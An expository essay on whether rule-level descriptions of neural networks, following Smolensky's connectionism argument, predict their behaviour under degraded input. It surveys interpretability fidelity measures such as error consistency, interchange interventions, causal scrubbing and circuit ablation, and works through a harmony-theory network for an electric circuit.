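# Whether rule-level descriptions of neural networks predict behaviour under degraded input

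## What it means for rules to describe a neural network

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding numbers, but people who study networks often describe them as if they followed a rule, ran a short algorithm or manipulated symbols. Such a rule-level description is far easier to understand than the thousands or billions of numbers behind it, and in familiar conditions it may match the network's behaviour exactly. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that the rules are exact only for problems with one definite answer and only when the network has unlimited time. Outside those conditions, in his view, the network no longer appears to follow rules.

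In a well-formed string of brackets, every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed, so `([])` is well formed and `([)]` is not. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020) describes a network trained on strings with two kinds of bracket to predict which characters could come next. Researchers then started from an empty string and followed up every character the network allowed. The network generated all 1,619 well-formed strings of up to ten characters and no others.

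When the researchers tested networks on more deeply nested strings, performance dropped gradually as depth increased. This counts against concluding that the network follows the bracket rule, which applies in the same way at any depth. The rule also doesn't predict the numbers the network computes for malformed input. No continuation can turn `([)` into a well-formed string, so the rule allows no next character, but the network still computes a number for every character it might output.

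### Units, weights and transformers

A neural network is made of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. The connections between units have weights, which may be positive or negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and applies a simple function to the total to get its own activation.

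The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives an example of a network in which two input units and one output unit compute the logical "and". Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and that the output unit switches on when its total input exceeds 0.65. One active input contributes 0.5, which is too little, and two contribute 1. The rule "on if and only if both inputs are on" therefore predicts the output perfectly when each input is either on or off. The rule doesn't apply to an input that is 40 per cent on, but the network still computes an output. If one input is 1 and the other is 0.4, the total is 0.7 and the output unit switches on.

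A training procedure sets the weights of a large network. It repeatedly presents examples, compares the network's output with the desired output, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Most networks also have hidden units between input and output. The examples do not specify what these units should compute, so researchers have to find out after training what they do compute.

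Much of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a list of numbers for each position, which it revises layer by layer. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on each of the others, and it may draw almost entirely on one. It recomputes these shares for every input. Another component then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

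In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers on strings with twenty kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. They tested the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. Accuracy was perfect on new strings similar to the training strings, and nearly perfect on unfamiliar arrangements within the same depth. On deeper strings it fell to about 75 per cent, which is well above chance but far short of what the bracket-matching rule requires.

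### Smolensky's claim

When Smolensky wrote, the dominant theory in cognitive science treated the mind as "something akin to a digital computer processing a symbolic language", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Connectionists modelled the mind with networks instead. Smolensky wanted to explain how a system with no rules among its parts could come to look as if it had them, and his explanation relies on two kinds of constraint.

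A hard constraint may never be broken, and it has consequences by itself. The bracket rule, for example, excludes `([)` whatever else is true. A soft constraint has a numerical strength, and others can outweigh it. Smolensky read each connection in a network as a soft constraint. A positive weight from unit *a* to unit *b* means "if *a* is active, *b* should be too", and the size of the weight is the constraint's strength. A single soft constraint implies nothing by itself, because the others may override it. Conclusions follow only from the whole set, and adding another constraint can overturn them.

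A similar competition occurs in language models. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on lines of computer code that lacked their closing parentheses. All seven were perfect when the line needed one or two. Most did poorly at three or four, and the GPT-2 models, an older family from OpenAI, got every four-parenthesis case wrong. Many components inside the models each raised the scores of some closing tokens, often the right and wrong ones together, and the total determined the answer. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right token in almost 100 per cent of cases, while the full model averaged 96 per cent. This head followed the rule almost exactly, but other components sometimes outweighed it.

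Smolensky's own example was a small network that answers questions about an electric circuit. If it is given a well-posed problem, meaning one whose information fixes a single answer, and unlimited time to settle, it will always reach the answer that the laws of circuits require. Hard rules therefore describe its competence, which is what it would do under ideal conditions. Its performance, which is what it actually does, comes from satisfying many soft constraints at once. When conditions are not ideal, "the illusion that the system has hard constraints inside is quickly dispelled".

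A system that reasons by strict logic can derive anything from contradictory premises and may derive nothing from insufficient ones. Smolensky claimed that the network instead satisfies as many constraints as it can when information is contradictory, and settles on one of the answers the information permits when there is too little. Its chance of reaching the right answer, he said, declines when it has less time. He therefore expected the rules to fail as a description while the behaviour stayed sensible. An experiment can test one of these predictions without testing the other.

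Smolensky could prove that the circuit network was correct under ideal conditions because its expertise was built in. A network that has learned from examples comes with no such proof, so for the bracket networks above, even the claim that the rule is exact under good conditions has to be tested.

Smolensky compared rule-level descriptions of a network to Newton's laws. Those laws are approximate, because the matter in everyday objects obeys quantum mechanics, but they predict the motion of those objects so well that engineers seldom need anything else. Likewise, a network appears "Newtonian" under ideal conditions, and only departures from those conditions reveal the underlying "quantum" system. He contrasted this with an ordinary computer, where a program corresponds exactly to its translation into machine code, so a programmer can predict the output from the program alone. He held that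 exact prediction of intuitive processing in a network requires describing the units and weights, and that any account in terms of rules is approximate.

Physicists who use Newton's laws know from the deeper theory roughly where those laws fail and by how much. Smolensky asked for the same with rule-level descriptions of neural networks. He said theory should "delineate the situations and the respects in which the symbolic approximation is valid" and explain why it is valid there.

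*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do with experiments on a common set of tasks, to map each theory's "domain of validity". No theory accounted for the whole pattern of results, and predictions tended to fail where performance depended on a feature of transformers that the theory left out. For example, every theory that applied classed bracket strings of limited depth as easy. Small transformers did learn these strings at every length used in training, up to 256, but transformers trained only on lengths up to 32 had limited success on longer ones. These theories describe a whole type of network, so they meet Smolensky's demand only indirectly, and the limits of a description of one particular trained network still have to be worked out separately.

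### Three departures from good conditions

Degraded conditions come in three main kinds, and the rule stands in a different relation to each.

A problem is ill-posed when its information is insufficient or contradictory, so that no single answer follows. Whether a problem is ill-posed depends on the task as well as the input. The string `([)` is contradictory if the task is to complete it, but if the task is to say whether it is well formed, the answer is no. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave the second task to five models that write out intermediate steps before answering, using strings of up to 500 brackets. Every problem was well posed, but the chance of a correct answer still fell roughly exponentially with length. When a problem is ill-posed, there may be no correct answer, and a description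 of the network can then be judged only by whether it predicts the output.

Reduced processing means less time, fewer computing steps, lower numerical precision or fewer working parts than the network normally has. Smolensky's argument concerned time, though he also pointed to experiments that damaged NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech, as a clue to how such systems degrade in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a network will often keep functioning after losing some units and connections because many of them share the work. In language models, written-out intermediate steps play a role similar to time. With those steps switched off, the five language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested were reliable only on tasks that amount to spotting one item in a list. With them switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to the largest size tested.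 Bracket strings were among the exceptions, probably because of the answer format. A bracket rule contains no term for time, so its prediction is the same with or without the intermediate steps.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives and those used to train it or to derive the description. Researchers call input from the original source in-distribution and other input out-of-distribution. The deeply nested strings are an example of distribution shift. The problem is well posed and the network has its usual resources, but the rule makes a definite prediction that is often false.

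This last departure is largely a later addition to Smolensky's argument. The circuit network had not learned from examples, so it had no range of training inputs to go beyond. Elsewhere in the article he asked how a network could learn to make valid inferences in a new environment, but the ideal conditions in his claim about rules are well-posed problems and unlimited time. The issue is hard to avoid with trained networks. They often handle new inputs well when these resemble old ones. But a network with many hidden units and little variety in its examples tends to memorise them and do poorly on anything else.

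Real cases can combine these departures. A string of 500 brackets takes more steps to process than a short one, and it may also be rarer in training. The decline that Laber and colleagues measured is not enough to tell which of these is responsible, and predicting the next failure would require knowing that.

### Outputs, steps and stored rules

Saying that a network follows the bracket rule may mean only that its outputs are the ones the rule requires. The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, called this fitting, and distinguished it from guiding, where the rule is among the causes of the behaviour. Behaviour can fit two different systems of rules equally well if both require the same outputs. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine made a similar point in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article. They argued that if rules only approximate what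 a network does, then the rules are right at most about which outputs go with which inputs, and the explanation based on them is "fantasy".

A theory can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. One task Altabaa and colleagues used was parity, which means deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Several theories predicted that transformers would fail at it because the kind of transformer they model cannot represent a solution. The transformers did fail, but they could not fit even their training examples, which points to a difficulty in learning. A different training method might therefore let the networks succeed, which would make the theories' prediction false.

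A stronger claim is that the description matches the network's internal steps. Friedman and colleagues found that their bracket networks resembled a human-written algorithm for the task. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to direct attention to the most recent unmatched bracket. If this is right, there is some reason to expect the behaviour to carry over to new strings, because the network could apply the same steps to them. It also suggests testing for failures at depths beyond ten, which the first layer never had to represent in training.

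The strongest claim is that the network stores the rule and looks it up. Smolensky thought a network able to process language could do this by holding a rule as a pattern of activity, retrieving it and carrying it out, much as a beginner in a foreign language recites a grammatical rule before speaking. But he held that most network knowledge is spread across connections that work all at once, and that its effect depends on what else the network has learned. His example was a child who reliably says "went", learns many regular verbs, and begins to say "goed". This would be puzzling if the child had stored "the past tense of *go* is *went*" as a separate rule, but if the connections work together across the whole vocabulary, new ones that favour *-ed* can override those that produced "went". The circuit network is a clearer case still, because its outputs under ideal conditions exactly match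 Ohm's law even though it contains no statement of the law.

These distinctions matter for inputs that nobody has tried. Friedman and colleagues hope that understanding a network will help people predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations and anticipate failures or unsafe behaviour. A description that holds only for inputs already tested is more convenient than a record of the tests, but predicts those cases no better. Conditions can also change without notice, as when a user leaves out a fact that the answer depends on or an operator cuts computing steps to save money. The rule then still gives predictions, with no sign that it no longer applies.

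A description of a network can be accurate even when the network makes mistakes. For the networks that Friedman and colleagues trained, "closes brackets correctly up to depth ten and becomes unreliable beyond that" is less elegant than the bracket rule but a better description, because it predicts errors as well as successes. Judging descriptions this way requires measuring fidelity, the share of inputs on which the description and the network give the same output, whether or not that output is correct.

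## How a description is scored against the network's behaviour

Fidelity is the probability that a description correctly predicts the network's answer on an input drawn from a stated set. It is written P(*D*(*x*) = *N*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *D*(*x*) is the answer the description predicts, and *N*(*x*) is the network's answer. Fidelity depends on the set of inputs, so one description can have high fidelity on short bracket strings and low fidelity on deeply nested ones. The fidelity gap is fidelity on typical input minus fidelity on degraded input. A poor description can have a small gap, or none at all if it matches the network half the time in both conditions, so both fidelities should be reported along with the gap.

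### When the description is the correct rule

The obvious description of a trained network is the correct rule for its task. The fidelity of that description equals the network's accuracy, since both count the inputs on which the network gives the correct answer. The bracket rule therefore predicted only about 75 per cent of the answers that the networks of Friedman and colleagues gave on the deeper strings. The correct rule fails to predict the network's answer whenever the network makes a mistake, so its fidelity gap is the network's loss of accuracy. Such a gap does not show whether another description would have predicted the mistakes.

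In an invented example, a network is right on 980 of 1,000 typical inputs, so the correct rule has a fidelity of 98 per cent. The network is right on 600 of 1,000 degraded inputs, so the rule's fidelity falls to 60 per cent, a gap of 38 points. A second description adds a fallback shortcut to the rule, such as "on very deep strings, close the type of bracket that was opened first". On the degraded inputs, it gives the network's answer for 580 of the 600 that the network gets right and 320 of the 400 that it gets wrong, so its fidelity is 90 per cent.

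| Description | Right answers matched (of 600) | Errors matched (of 400) | Fidelity on degraded input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 600 | 0 | 60% |
| Rule with shortcut | 580 | 320 | 90% |

If the rule with the shortcut also scores 98 per cent on typical input, its gap is only 8 points. The network is no more accurate than before, but this rule largely predicts its behaviour.

The most informative score is agreement on errors, the share of the network's mistakes for which the description predicts the same wrong answer. It is zero for the correct rule and 80 per cent for the rule with the shortcut. Any description that solves the task will match the network's right answers, however the network reaches them, but wrong answers are harder to match by luck. With twenty kinds of bracket, there are nineteen wrong ways to close each one, so a description that repeatedly predicts the same wrong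 answer as the network has probably captured something about how the network works.

This is hard to measure precisely on typical input, where the invented network makes only 20 errors. If a description matched 16 of them, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points. With 400 errors and the same match rate, it would be about 4 points.

### Chance agreement and trivial baselines

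Researchers who compare image-recognition networks with people face a similar problem, because two accurate systems agree on most images whatever they have in common. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. It records only whether each system is right or wrong on each input, and computes

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

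where expected agreement is what two systems with those accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains, the uncorrected overlap mostly restates accuracy, while κ isolates which items a system fails.

In the invented example, suppose the rule with the shortcut gives the right answer on the 80 network errors it does not match, so it is right on 660 inputs. Expected agreement is then 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.53, and κ is about 0.79. For the correct rule, κ is 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the two systems is always right.

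They also show that κ is noisy and cannot be high when the two accuracies differ widely. In their simulations, the confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference earlier work had found between people and machines. Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so in testing descriptions it can supplement agreement on errors but can't replace it.

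A description also has to beat predictions that require no understanding of the network. Suppose the invented task has only two answers, yes and no, and degraded input makes the network answer "no" 900 times out of 1,000. The description "it always answers no" then has a fidelity of 90 per cent, as high as the rule with the shortcut. If 380 of the 400 errors are incorrect "no" answers, it also matches 95 per cent of the errors. But if the chance correction is applied to the answers themselves, instead of to whether they are right, κ is 0, because a constant "no" would be expected to agree with the network 90 per cent of the time by chance.

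Useful baselines include the network's most common answer, the correct rule, and a description that errs as often as the network but at random. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that many methods lack adequate baselines and that researchers often report carefully selected examples. Among other measures, they propose testing how much more often people correctly predict the network's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation than when they don't, which suits rule-level descriptions well.

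### Problems without a single answer

When an ill-posed input has no correct answer, neither accuracy nor agreement on errors can be measured. A strict rule may also give no usable prediction, because it permits no answer, several answers or every answer.

A description's score can depend on how the evaluator treats inputs for which the rule gives no single answer. Leaving them all out can make a poor description look excellent. If any permitted answer counts as a match, a rule that permits every answer gets perfect fidelity. A fair report states how often the rule gives a single answer and how often that answer matches the network's. If a rule gives a single answer on 200 of 1,000 ill-posed inputs and the network gives the same answer on 190 of them, fidelity is 95 per cent on those 200, but the rule has correctly predicted the network's answer on only 19 per cent of all 1,000 inputs.

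A description can do better by predicting a distribution, for example that the network will choose each of two permitted answers half the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Call them *P* and *Q*, and let *M* be their average. Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the sum, over all answers, of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*), with *p* and *m* the probabilities that *P* and *M* give to the answer. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answer.

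Suppose the network answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Predicting an even split gives a divergence of about 0.03 from this distribution, and predicting "always A" gives about 0.17. But if the evaluator draws one answer from each distribution and counts matches, "always A" matches 70 per cent of the time and the even split only 50 per cent. The two measures rank the descriptions in opposite orders, so researchers studying ill-posed problems have to specify whether a description should predict the most likely answer or the whole distribution. The divergence can also compare other distributions inside a network. Friedman and colleagues use it to compare the shares of attention that a head gives to each position.

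Some descriptions predict only whether the network will be right, by giving each input a score. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) evaluates such scores with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input the network gets right has a higher score than a randomly chosen input it gets wrong. If two right cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong cases score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the correct order, so AUC-ROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The measure is not inflated when the network is nearly always right, which makes it useful for comparing typical with degraded input. However, it depends only on the order of the scores, and a high value doesn't mean the description predicts which wrong answer the network will give.

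### Testing the internal steps

All of these measures compare outputs. To test whether a network also goes through the steps in a description, researchers change a value inside it and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, record an internal value, and use it to replace the corresponding value in a run on another input.

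The bracket networks, for example, appear to use nesting depth to find the bracket they must close. Suppose a researcher has found where a network stores the depth. The string `([` has a depth of 2 and the string `[` has a depth of 1, but the next closing bracket for both must be `]`. The researcher copies the stored depth from the end of `[` to the end of `([`. According to the description, the network should now match the most recent opening bracket at depth 1, which is `(`, and predict `)`. Since `]` is correct for both original strings, a prediction of `)` is good evidence that the network uses depth as described. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the description give the same output.

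This test is based on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present as a foundation for research on networks' internal mechanisms (*Causal Abstraction*, 2025). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

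The score depends heavily on which kinds of map are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. They then trained flexible maps on language models whose weights were still random. These models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", yet interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which assumes that networks store information linearly. Running the same procedure on an untrained network is a sensible control, because a similar score there would mean that the score came from the map rather than from anything the trained network had learned.

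Swaps also test a description only on the internal values that the chosen inputs produce. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that in practice researchers may be unable to check arbitrary values, only those that arise in the network itself. Strings nested at most ten deep never produce a depth of eleven, so a perfect score on them does not show how the network handles that depth. An overall score can hide failures even within the tested range, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for the parts of the input space where a description holds completely. For degraded input, the obvious step is to keep the map found on typical input and score the swaps on degraded input separately.

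Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sets out a more demanding procedure, which makes many replacements at once. Its example is a network that receives three numbers. In the description being tested, one part of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another part does the same for the second number, and the third number doesn't matter. If this is right, the first part's activation for an input that begins with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for an input that begins with 8, and anything computed from the third number should be replaceable with a value from any other input. The procedure works backwards from the output, making random replacements of both kinds, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

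Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the description, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many closing parentheses as opening ones, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. Two versions, each detailing how some of these heads work, preserved 88 and 84 per cent of performance. A version combining these details preserved 72 per cent, since a more specific description permits more replacements and so has more ways to fail.

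The percentages make the results look better than they are. Zero on this scale was the loss, a measure of error, that the network would have with shuffled labels. The network was very confident, so this loss was enormous. At 72 per cent, the altered network still had a higher loss than a constant guess would.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data, which is a serious limitation when training examples fit more than one rule. It may also pass an incomplete description. Some parts of a network suppress a shortcut where it doesn't apply, and a description that omits them can score higher on inputs where the shortcut works. Those parts may determine how the network behaves on unfamiliar input.

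### How scores depend on the method

Many studies describe a circuit, a small set of a network's components that supposedly produces some behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They can replace each outside activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation).

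Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit that completes sentences with "Mary" or another name. The original study found that the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable choices of what to ablate and how, some scores exceeded 100 per cent or fell below zero. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and predicting a particular failure requires accuracy on individual cases.

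Part of the reason is that the circuit's task depends on the kind of ablation. Every test sentence must be completed with a name. Mean and resample ablation preserve information that is the same in all the test sentences, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. Redwood Research favours resampling because zeros and averages can put the network into states it never normally enters. This is a particular problem in studies of degraded input, where damage from the ablation could be mistaken for an effect of the degraded input.

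Recent work has made the statistics more reliable but has not settled which test to use. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats fidelity as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and calculates confidence intervals for it. One simplified version of a digit-recognition network had a fidelity of 0.984 when each internal value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 0.559 when the chance was 50 per cent. Both figures are valid, but they measure fidelity under different distributions of interventions.

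Asiaee also tested circuits for the name-completion task and found that they recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the behaviour, with narrow confidence intervals. The method cuts off individual scores at 0 and 100 per cent. This keeps extreme values from dominating the average, but it also means that a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference gets the same score as one that reproduces it exactly. Asiaee acknowledges that a precise estimate doesn't show that the measure captures the mechanism of interest.

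The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outscored 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each task's circuit with both random components and the circuits of other tasks, which is a harder test. Across six tasks and five models, ablating a task's circuit of attention heads and other large components usually did more harm than ablating a random set of similar components. But with one method of finding circuits, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, and with another method by 5.4 points more. The results held under mean ablation too. Most of these circuits evidently contain components that the model needs for almost anything, so the harm from ablating a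 circuit is weak evidence of how the model performs that particular task.

Even a reliable ablation effect may not show what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that other components can partly compensate for a missing attention head, and that how much they compensate varies between inputs. A head that seems unimportant on typical input could therefore matter more on degraded input, if other components compensate less there.

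### What makes a test severe

A test is severe if a wrong description would probably fail it. Before running the network, researchers need to fix the description's predictions, including which wrong answers the network will give, and identify the inputs for which the description makes no prediction. They also need to fix the set of inputs, the kind of intervention and the measure, since any of these can change the result. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate fidelity. Asiaee's intervals remain valid under repeated checking, and the method also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures, provided they reweight the results to represent the original set of inputs.

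Testing a network at several levels of degradation is more informative than comparing one good condition with one bad one. The image-recognition data that Klein and colleagues reanalysed covers 17 kinds of corruption, most at several intensities. If corruption is so severe that a network's answers are almost random, every description does about equally badly. Smaller steps make it possible to test a description's prediction of where errors begin. For example, the claim that a bracket network is reliable up to depth ten can be checked by measuring accuracy at successive depths around ten, and it is wrong if accuracy starts to fall at eight.

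The test inputs must also be ones that weren't used to develop the description. In the invented example, someone could have found the fallback shortcut by studying the 400 errors and adjusting the rule until it matched 320 of them. Its 90 per cent fidelity would then partly reflect that fitting, and it might predict the network's behaviour on another 1,000 degraded inputs little better than the correct rule does.

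## Theory and simulation: a network that answers questions about an electric circuit

The circuit network behind Smolensky's claim is small enough that its behaviour can be calculated on paper, whether it is given a well-posed problem, an ill-posed one or too little time. Mary Riley and Smolensky built it to model how an expert answers simple physics questions without consciously applying formulas. *A Parallel Model of (Sequential) Problem Solving* (Riley and Smolensky, 1984) describes the network and a simulation of it. *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (Smolensky, 1986) gives the full mathematical framework, called harmony theory, with the proofs.

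### The circuit and its units

The circuit is a battery connected to two resistors in series. Seven quantities describe it: the resistances R1 and R2, their total Rtotal, the voltages V1 and V2 across the two resistors, the battery's voltage Vtotal, and the current. A typical question is what happens to the other quantities if R2 goes up while R1 and Vtotal stay the same. The network represents only whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same.

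Two units, called features, represent each quantity, for 14 features in all. The first is +1 if the quantity changes and −1 if it doesn't. The second is +1 for up and −1 for down, and means nothing if the quantity stays the same. To pose a problem, the researchers fix the features whose values are known, let the network settle, and read the answer from the others.

Five equations govern the circuit:

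- V1 = current × R1
- V2 = current × R2
- Vtotal = current × Rtotal
- Vtotal = V1 + V2
- Rtotal = R1 + R2

Each equation links three quantities. Each quantity can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, but the equation permits only 13 of them. If the current falls and R1 stays the same, for example, V1 must fall. If the current rises and R1 falls, V1 can do any of the three, depending on the sizes of the two changes. The network has one further unit for each permitted combination, which Smolensky called a knowledge atom. The five equations give 65 knowledge atoms in total.

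An atom is either active or inactive. It has a positive connection to each feature that should be +1 in its combination and a negative connection to each feature that should be −1. It has no connection to the direction feature of a quantity that stays the same, so it has between three and six connections. The first three equations are all Ohm's law. The network represents this law only through 39 atoms for permitted combinations and has no atoms for forbidden ones.

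### Harmony as a count of satisfied equations

A state of the network consists of a value for every feature and every atom. Its harmony is

H = Σ σ(*m* − K),

where the sum runs over the active atoms. For each atom, σ is its strength and *m* measures how well it matches the features: the number that agree with its connections minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of connections. K is a threshold that sets how good a match must be before activating the atom raises harmony. In the circuit network every atom has a strength of 1.

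If K is 0.75, activating an atom that matches exactly (*m* = 1) raises the harmony by 0.25. An atom with six connections and one disagreement has *m* = 4/6, so activating it lowers the harmony by about 0.08. A single disagreement lowers *m* more in an atom with fewer connections. So only exact matches raise the harmony, and this holds for any K between 2/3 and 1.

Any setting of the features describes one combination of changes for each equation. If the equation permits that combination, exactly one of its atoms matches; otherwise, none does. The highest harmony an answer can reach is therefore 0.25 times the number of equations it satisfies. An answer that satisfies all five can reach 1.25, the maximum for any state.

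Harmony theory justifies this function more generally. It treats every problem as filling in missing features with their most probable values, given how often certain patterns occur. Suppose the only known frequency is that the first of two features is positive 80 per cent of the time. The least committal guess assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of the two combinations in which the first feature is positive, and 0.1 to each of the other two. Smolensky proved that the most probable completions under the least committal guess are the states of highest harmony, provided that K is high enough for only exact matches to count and the strengths are set to fit the known frequencies.

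### How the network searches

The network has to find a state of high harmony without checking every possibility. It starts with the atoms inactive and the unknown features set at random. It then updates its free units again and again, using the rule

prob(value = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−I/T)).

Here I is the harmony the network would have if the unit took the value 1, minus the harmony it would have otherwise. A unit can compute I using only the values of the units connected to it. T, the computational temperature, controls how random the choice is. For an atom that matches exactly, I is 0.25. At T = 4 the atom becomes active on about 52 per cent of updates, barely more than chance, and at T = 0.05 it becomes active on about 99 per cent.

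If T stays fixed for long enough, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(H/T). The function is exponential because, when a network consists of two unconnected parts, their harmonies add while the probabilities of their independent states multiply, and exponentials are the only continuous functions that turn addition into multiplication.

Starting the network at a low temperature, T, is impractical, even though a low T strongly favours the best state. Smolensky explained in *The Mathematical Role of Self-Consistency in Parallel Computation* that the time the network needs to reach the probabilities for a given T grows extremely rapidly as T falls. If the network starts hot and cools gradually, it first rules out very poor states and then makes finer distinctions.

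According to the theorem about unlimited time, if this cooling brings T to zero slowly enough, the probability that the network ends in a state of highest harmony approaches 1. The proof, by Stuart and Donald Geman, requires T to stay above a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of steps. On a schedule that follows this limit, halving the temperature means squaring the number of steps, so a network that reaches one temperature after a thousand steps reaches half that temperature only after a million.

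### Three problems worked through

In the well-posed problem, R2 goes up and R1 and Vtotal stay the same. Rtotal is the sum of R1 and R2, so it must rise, and the current must therefore fall. V1 falls with the current because R1 is constant, so V2 must rise to keep Vtotal the same. The last equation, V2 = current × R2, allows this, because V2 can change in either direction when the current falls and R2 rises. Only one answer satisfies all five equations, so the network finds it if it cools slowly enough, and the equations then predict its output exactly.

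If the only information is that R2 goes up, 47 answers satisfy all five equations. The current falls in 29 of them, rises in 13 and stays the same in 5. All 47 have a harmony of 1.25, and the network will settle on one of them.

The theory also predicts how often the network will give each answer. Slow cooling makes all the states of highest harmony equally likely, but some answers correspond to more states than others. When a quantity stays the same, its direction feature can take either value without affecting the harmony, so each unknown quantity that stays the same doubles the number of states with that answer. The 47 answers correspond to 103 different settings of the unknown features. The current stays the same in 22 of these settings, or 21 per cent, but in only 11 per cent of the answers. The higher figure results from how the researchers coded "same", so it can't be predicted from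 the circuit equations without a description of the units.

One contradictory problem keeps Vtotal and Rtotal the same but raises the current. This breaks Vtotal = current × Rtotal whatever the other quantities do, so no answer can have a harmony above 1.00. Two answers reach that value. In one, R1 and V1 rise while R2 and V2 fall, and the other is the reverse. Leaving both resistances unchanged, which may seem more natural, reduces the best harmony to 0.75 because both voltages would then rise while their total stayed the same, breaking a second equation.

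Treated as hard rules, the circuit equations give no usable prediction here. But a slightly different rule, "give an answer that breaks as few equations as possible", predicts that the network will settle on one of these two answers. It also covers the well-posed problem. With unlimited time, then, contradictory information makes one rule-level description of this network fail, but not all of them. The second rule works because all the atoms have equal strength. If the strengths differed, the rule would have to weight the equations accordingly.

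### Too little time and missing atoms

The theorem gives no guarantee for a network that cools too quickly or stops too soon, but the probabilities at a fixed temperature give some idea of what to expect. At temperature T, a state whose harmony is higher by d is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other state. The best answer to the well-posed problem has a harmony of 1.25, and an answer that breaks one equation can reach 1.00, so the odds favouring the best answer over such an answer are about 2.7 to 1 at T = 0.25 and 148 to 1 at T = 0.05. These odds compare two individual states and assume the network has reached equilibrium at that temperature, so they don't translate directly into a success rate.

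The closest wrong answers do suggest what kind of mistake is likely. Exactly four answers to the well-posed problem break just one equation:

| Rtotal | Current | V1 | V2 | Equation broken | Highest harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | down | up | none | 1.25 |
| up | down | same | same | V1 = current × R1 | 1.00 |
| up | down | up | down | V1 = current × R1 | 1.00 |
| up | down | down | same | Vtotal = V1 + V2 | 1.00 |
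| up | down | down | down | Vtotal = V1 + V2 | 1.00 |

All four answers have the correct total resistance and current, but get one or both of the voltages wrong. A network that had nearly finished settling should therefore make mistakes about the voltages more often than about the current. Counting how many equations each answer breaks predicts which mistakes should be most common, whereas the circuit equations alone don't predict any mistakes.

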